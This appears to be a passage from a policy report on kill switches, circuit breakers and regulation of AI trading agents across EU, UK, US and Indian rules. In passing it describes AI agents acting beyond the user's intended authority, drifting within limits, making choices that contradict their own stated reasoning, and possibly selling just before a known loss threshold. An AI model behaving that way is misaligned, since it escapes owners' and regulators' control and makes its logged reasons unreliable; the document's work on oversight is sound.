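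Later research mostly supports the critics on China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the pauses delayed the market's adjustment to news and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull towards an individual stock's daily price ceiling became up to six times stronger as the index approached its circuit-breaker trigger, but this finding was based on a small group of stocks.

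Whether circuit breakers help in general is less clear. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which volatility rises sharply near the trigger, making a pause more likely. US data supported the model's predictions, but the overall effect on investors could be good or bad. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a simulation that includes stop-losses, found that circuit breakers limit the damage from mistaken orders in a single stock. This case is closer to a malfunctioning trading agent than to a national market reacting to bad economic news.

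Halts on individual agents should cause less of a rush to trade before the halt. Other traders do not know the trigger, and an owner who wants to sell during the freeze can do so by hand. A trigger based on speed also has no fixed price that traders would try to get ahead of. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds that, on exchanges, a pause based on volatility has weaker side effects than one based on a price level.

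A language model could still create a small magnet effect. If its prompt includes a rule that trading stops at a 3% loss, it may sell everything at 2.9%. Wang and Saxena's prompt included a position limit but apparently no loss limit, so their results do not show whether models would do this. The simplest precaution is to leave the loss limit out of the prompt and tell the agent about it only after the halt.

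### When the buyers halt too

A freeze worked in the simulation partly because it stopped sellers while the value traders kept buying. In the Flash Crash, many of the firms that withdrew had been providing the buy orders.

In one check, Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' buying, much as if half of those traders had stopped. Without any AI agents, the smaller seller's effect grew from 2.6% to 5.1% and the larger one's from 9.2% to 18.4%. Halting half the value traders could therefore do as much harm as 400 badly behaved agents.

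The right response to a price shock depends on what the agent normally does. An agent that trades at whatever price is available should freeze. A market maker with reliable prices should withdraw only partly, as described earlier, and can also offer to trade smaller amounts, with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. It still needs a firm limit on its position, because someone with real news may be selling to it.

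Many freezes that start together will also end together. In the simulation, each agent waited for its next scheduled decision after the freeze, which spread out the restart. If a broker's agents all resume trading as soon as the freeze ends, they could create a new burst of orders. A random delay of up to ten minutes for each agent would probably prevent this, given how much the varied cycles helped.

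In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulation that compares portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. They will study what makes the managers' decisions more or less similar. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that such work could also explore market-wide kill switches. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had published no results. Because the project focuses on how managers divide money between investments, its results may be more useful for understanding herding over days or weeks than halts that must happen within a minute.

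## What regulators and the industry require or propose

No regulator yet requires a switch that stops AI agents across a whole market. The binding rules on stopping automated trading mostly predate language-model agents and apply to any software that decides on orders. Regulators have since added non-binding guidance on AI and are discussing further measures in speeches and meetings. A claim that "regulators require kill switches" could refer to any of these, so it is worth checking who must have the switch and what it must stop.

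### What European law requires of a trading firm

The pre-trade checks and shutdown duties described earlier come from the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6. It applies in the EU, and the UK kept a copy after leaving. Article 12 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

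Article 12 requires a kill switch to cancel orders but does not mention blocking new ones. A system that cancelled every order and then let the agent send them all again would satisfy the article's wording but would not stop the agent from trading. Other articles address this. Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and Article 15 requires automatic blocks on orders that would endanger the firm's own risk limits. A designer should therefore combine blocking and cancelling in one command, even though the regulation lists them separately.

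ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to combine switches with written procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all of the firm's orders or any subset of them. If an agent trades through three systems, three operators acting on one phone call would probably be enough, but a procedure that let each desk decide for itself would not.

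These rules still apply to a firm that requires a person to approve each order, according to ESMA's 2026 briefing. If an agent proposes buying 400 shares at $40 and a trader clicks "approve", this counts as algorithmic trading because software chose the price and quantity. It does not count if the agent only points out a promising company and the trader decides on the order and places it by hand.

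RTS 6 also regulates the people around the switch:

- Compliance staff must be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times.
- The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time whenever the firm is sending orders.
- Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds.
- A firm that wants to send an order its controls have blocked may do so only for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it.

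The monitoring rule makes overnight trading expensive. An agent that trades 23 hours a day, five days a week, needs 230 hours of monitoring a week across the two functions, or nearly six full-time jobs, although the same people can watch many agents. The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The regulation requires a response "as soon as possible", and at Citigroup in 2022 the main problem was that nobody acted on the alerts in time. Alerts also cannot replace hard limits, because an agent sending four $2,000 orders a second could place $40,000 of orders before an alert appeared.

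One testing rule suits slow agents badly. Every year, a firm must show that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest number of messages in the previous six months. This is a demanding test for a fast trading firm, but an agent that never sent more than 20 messages a day would only have to handle 40, even though a faulty execution program could send thousands. A designer should therefore test the switch at the highest rate the gateway accepts.

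### What the exchange must be able to do

A companion regulation, RTS 7, covers trading venues. FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* contains the UK version of the relevant article. A venue must limit how many orders each member can send per second, run its own pre-trade controls and be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three circumstances:

1. The member asks for it because it cannot delete its own orders.
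2. The order book contains erroneous duplicates.
3. The venue or the regulator has ordered a suspension.

An exchange that sees a member's agent trading strangely can therefore act without the member's consent, but it normally has to order a suspension first unless the orders are erroneous duplicates. It can suspend only one trader's access or the whole member, which would also stop trading unrelated to the agent. The list also covers clients with sponsored access, who send orders to the venue under a member's code without using the member's systems. An ordinary retail customer is on neither list and has to go through the broker.

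The article requires venues to publish their policies on suspension, cancellation and their members' duty to run a kill function. A designer can read these policies to learn in advance what an exchange will do and whom to call.

### European guidance on AI

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, specifically mentions AI. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA sets out how it thinks supervisors should apply both to AI. The briefing is non-binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it, but national supervisors are likely to use it. Four of its points affect how to build a trading agent.

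A firm should set its pre-trade limits for the full range of possible trading signals and consider whether the technology that produces those signals is deterministic. An agent may usually suggest moving 1% or 2% of a portfolio, but nothing in a language model prevents it from suggesting 100%, so the limits have to work for that suggestion too. The firm also cannot rely only on the exchange's controls.

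ESMA lists changes that may require new tests, including retraining a machine-learning component, replacing an outside supplier and altering a kill switch's logic. ESMA also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. A firm that rents its model should therefore stay on one version, where the supplier allows this, and test the next one before switching.

A firm must be able to suspend or end outsourced algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or help. A firm could meet this standard with a block at its own gateway, but not with a stop button on the AI company's website.

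Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This may be the hardest point to satisfy with a language model. Qu and Chen found that agents often made allocations that did not follow their own analysis, so a log of the model's stated reasons is weak evidence of how it decides.

How well firms comply with the older rules is only partly known. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many placed the controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly organisational. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for a control, some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked, and some users of outside algorithms knew little about how the supplier had developed them.

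That last weakness matters most for AI agents because few trading firms build their own language models. The FCA created no new requirements and published no findings on whether the firms' kill functions worked. The sample was small and consisted of firms that trade with their own money, so it is weak evidence about retail brokers.

### Trading agents and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, so this requirement does not apply to trading agents. The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, and ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review.

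An agent that talks directly to customers may still have to meet the Act's transparency requirements, such as making clear that it is an AI. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. A vendor who says the AI Act requires a kill switch for trading agents is therefore wrong about both the Act's scope and its timing, though RTS 6 may require the customer to have one.

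### US rules for stocks

The main US rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to others. They must have checks that reject duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with an erroneous price or size. Brokers must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. They must review the checks every year, and their chief executives must certify that the checks comply with the rule.

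Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paid $12 million. The SEC criticised it for, among other things, lacking guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. So although the rule does not use the term "kill switch", a broker that could reject individual orders but not stop a runaway program would be taking a serious legal risk.

The rule does much less for the owner of a small account. Suppose an agent with $20,000 in cash reads a fake headline and loses $8,000 on badly timed trades. If it never borrows and each order has a normal price and size, its trades might stay within every limit the rule requires. The rule protects the broker and the market from orders the customer cannot pay for or did not mean to send. It also applies to the broker with access to the exchange, and retail brokers often pass orders to another firm that has this access.

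FINRA's rules cover the retail broker more directly. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 guidance, notes that these rules are meant to be technologically neutral and still apply when firms use AI. One of them requires every broker to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. The guidance also lists risks of AI agents, including acting beyond the user's intended authority and making decisions that nobody can trace afterwards.

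FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict its behaviour. A broker does not break a rule just by leaving out one of these suggestions. But if an agent caused serious losses, a broker that had considered none of them would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

### US rules for futures

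The CFTC, which regulates US futures and other derivatives, came close to requiring kill switches. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required trading firms to be able to disengage their algorithms immediately, cancel some or all resting orders and block new ones. This defined a kill switch more fully than Europe's Article 12 does. The proposal also included duties for clearing firms and exchanges.

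The industry strongly opposed the proposal, especially a provision that would have given the government access to firms' source code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three broad principles for futures exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Clearing firms also have to screen electronic orders automatically against risk limits.

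The designer of a futures-trading agent must work within the controls of the exchange and the clearing firm, but no CFTC rule specifically requires the trading firm to build its own kill switch. The CFTC's principles let each exchange choose its methods, which makes them easier to keep up to date. However, two exchanges can offer quite different switches, and a firm that trades on both has to learn how each one works.

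In September, the CFTC (2026) returned to the subject, announcing a series of public forums. The first, on AI and agentic finance, was set for October 28. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the agenda included whether and how the agency's rules should apply when autonomous agents carry out transactions for market participants. The CFTC did not propose a new rule. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the chairman, Michael Selig, promised an approach mindful of the risks and asked the industry for feedback.

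### India, and how the binding rules compare

Of these regulators, only India's SEBI wrote its rules with retail customers' algorithms in mind. Its circular requires brokers to tag algorithmic orders and exchanges to be able to use a kill switch on a particular algorithm. If an algorithm is a "black box", meaning its users cannot see the logic, the provider must register as a research analyst and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A commercial agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box. If every model update counted as a change of logic, the provider could have to register the agent several times a year.

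| Rule | Who must comply | What they must be able to do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 12 (EU, UK) | Firms that trade by algorithm | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders | The firm's decision |
| RTS 6, Article 15 (EU, UK) | The same firms | Block or cancel orders outside set limits | Automatic |
| RTS 7, Article 18 (EU, UK) | Trading venues | Cancel a member's unexecuted orders | A request, duplicate orders or a suspension |
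| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US stocks) | Brokers with access to an exchange | Reject orders above credit, price or size limits | Automatic |
| CFTC risk principles (US futures) | Futures exchanges | Put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls | Automatic |
| SEBI circular (India) | Exchanges, with tagging by brokers | Stop the orders of one algorithm | Pre-defined conditions |

None of these rules requires anyone to close the agent's positions after a halt, or to halt an agent because its model's behaviour has drifted. A European firm that noticed such drift would still have to deal with it under its general duties. A system built only to meet these rules would therefore have good controls on orders and a way to cancel them, but no monitor for an agent that slowly goes wrong within its limits.

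### What the industry recommends

FIA's 2024 recommendations, many of which earlier sections describe, are voluntary. They overlap heavily with RTS 6 but are more practical, because people who run trading systems wrote them. For example, FIA recommends a separate route for cancelling orders when the trading connection fails. Article 12 of RTS 6 does not mention one, so a firm could satisfy the article and still be unable to cancel its orders during a network failure.

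FIA also spreads controls across the trader, the broker and the exchange, and assigns each the settings it is best placed to choose. This suits AI agents because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions should not be able to change the broker's limits.

FIA suggests that a kill switch may be redundant if everyone has adequate pre-trade controls, but European law makes no such exception (Article 12). FIA's suggestion warrants some caution because it represents an industry that would have to pay for additional controls.

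### The Bank of England's questions

Deputy Governor Breeden went further than most officials in her speech of June 30, 2026, by asking whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI sets off a crash. She did not announce a policy, but raised this as one of several questions that simulations could explore, including whether designers could build public policy objectives into agents' goals. She also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

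She was blunter about human approval. She said the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes. More sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed", she said. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

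A market-wide switch for AI agents would face practical problems that an ordinary circuit breaker does not. A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, whereas this switch would require a definition of AI and a reliable label on every order. If AI agents were providing many of the buy orders, switching them all off could also make a crash worse, as removing half of the buyers did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

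The Bank of England has also discussed kill switches with its Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and universities. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record the members' views, which are not Bank policy. Members thought agents could decide so quickly that kill switches and circuit breakers would be harder to use in time. Some worried that a kill switch could itself cause damage, for instance if shutting off a system blocked payments across the financial sector.

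The payment problem also exists on a smaller scale. US shares normally settle one business day after the trade, so a firm that halts its agent on Monday still has to pay on Tuesday for the shares the agent bought that day. If the switch disables the whole account, including payments, the firm could fail to pay for them. A trading halt should therefore apply only to orders, not to payments, deliveries or collateral.

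According to the Bank of England's minutes of the consortium's June meeting, one working group proposed a four-step response when an AI system behaves unexpectedly: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, decide on the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. One member suggested that agents which influence customers' behaviour on a large scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches. Members also said that having a person in the loop may not be practical everywhere, and they suggested more war games, in which firms rehearse bad outcomes.

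The last two steps seem to be in the wrong order for a trading agent. Knight Capital's staff spent about 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. A freeze is easy to reverse, so a firm should usually contain the problem before diagnosing it.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Technology-neutral rules apply equally whether a person, a simple program or a language model decides on the trade. The argument for them is strongest at the order gateway, where a price collar rejects a bid 20% above the market regardless of who or what made it. Nobody has to decide whether the software counts as AI, and the rules do not become outdated when a new kind of model appears.

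FINRA takes this position, and several members of the Bank of England's consortium defended it. They pointed out that principles such as financial stability and consumer protection apply regardless of technology. Some also doubted that markets full of AI agents would pose risks that earlier algorithmic trading did not. At the June meeting, members noted that techniques for building guardrails around AI models are increasingly well established.

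Critics respond that some assumptions behind the rules no longer hold. RTS 6 requires firms to test that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. This is reasonable for a program that gives the same answer each time, but a successful test proves less about a language model, which may produce a different trade when the same situation recurs. Consortium members also raised unpredictability, and added that suppliers can change a model at short notice, possibly affecting many firms at once.

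The rules also apply to each firm separately. Breeden is concerned about whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what many agents do together. In the simulated crashes, no agent had to break a limit. Each sold 300 shares it owned, a sale that would pass every check in RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because consortium members who supported neutral principles also accepted that higher-risk uses might need system-specific controls, such as predefined circuit breakers. The existing rules for individual orders seem good enough for AI agents, and a separate set for AI would mostly repeat them. The case for new rules is stronger in three areas: testing models that vary from run to run, dealing with suppliers' updates, and coordinating halts across firms. Regulators could cover the first two with guidance, as ESMA has begun to do. Coordinating halts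 would probably need new powers or agreements, because no broker can see what agents are doing at other brokers.

### When a customer's own agent trades through a broker

The rules are least clear when a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account. At least three parties are involved: the customer who chose the agent and wrote its instructions, the company that supplies the model, and the broker that accepts the orders.

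European rules require brokers to control direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders straight to an exchange under the broker's trading code. The client's orders must always pass through pre-trade controls that only the broker can set. The broker must be able to stop these orders and must examine the client's own controls before granting access. If the client is not a regulated investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance with the trading rules.

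Most retail agents trade through ordinary online brokerage, which generally does not count as direct electronic access. Under ESMA's briefing, when one party's algorithm generates orders and another party executes them, the executing party counts as engaging in algorithmic trading. If it is the only investment firm involved, it is responsible for compliance. ESMA seems to have had professional firms in mind, but the same reasoning would make a broker responsible for compliance when a private customer uses a home-made agent. A cautious European broker should assume that it is responsible, although no binding text says so plainly.

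India reaches a similar result by making brokers responsible for tagging and monitoring orders from customers' software. US brokers must supervise their business, and those with access to an exchange must check every order. Yet Robinhood and tastytrade hold customers responsible for their agents' trades.

These positions are compatible because a contract between a broker and its customer settles who bears the loss on a bad trade, but not who must answer to the regulator for a missing control. If a customer's agent sent 10,000 duplicate orders, the customer could owe money for the ones that filled, and the SEC could penalise the broker for failing to reject the duplicates.

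There are good arguments for placing more of the responsibility on the broker. It can see every order in the account, can block the agent even if the customer is asleep, and earns money from the trading. Customers who need an agent because they lack experience are also unlikely to build good controls themselves. But the broker did not choose the model, cannot read its instructions, and may not know when the customer replaces it. If brokers had to pay for every foolish trade by an agent, they would probably stop accepting any agents but their own.

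Reviewing each agent in advance, as brokers must for clients with direct access, would not work for retail customers. At half an hour per review, Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agentic accounts would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year, and many reviews would be out of date by the end. Limits at the broker's gateway are far cheaper and do not depend on which model the customer uses.

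A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The broker would limit order size and total exposure, provide a stop button that also cancels resting orders, and tell customers exactly what the button does. The customer would be responsible for choosing the agent and for losses within those limits. The model's supplier has almost no duties under the trading rules described here, because RTS 6 leaves a firm fully responsible for software it buys. Brokers and trading firms therefore have a strong reason to demand advance notice of model updates in their contracts, but a retail customer with a monthly subscription has little power to demand the same.
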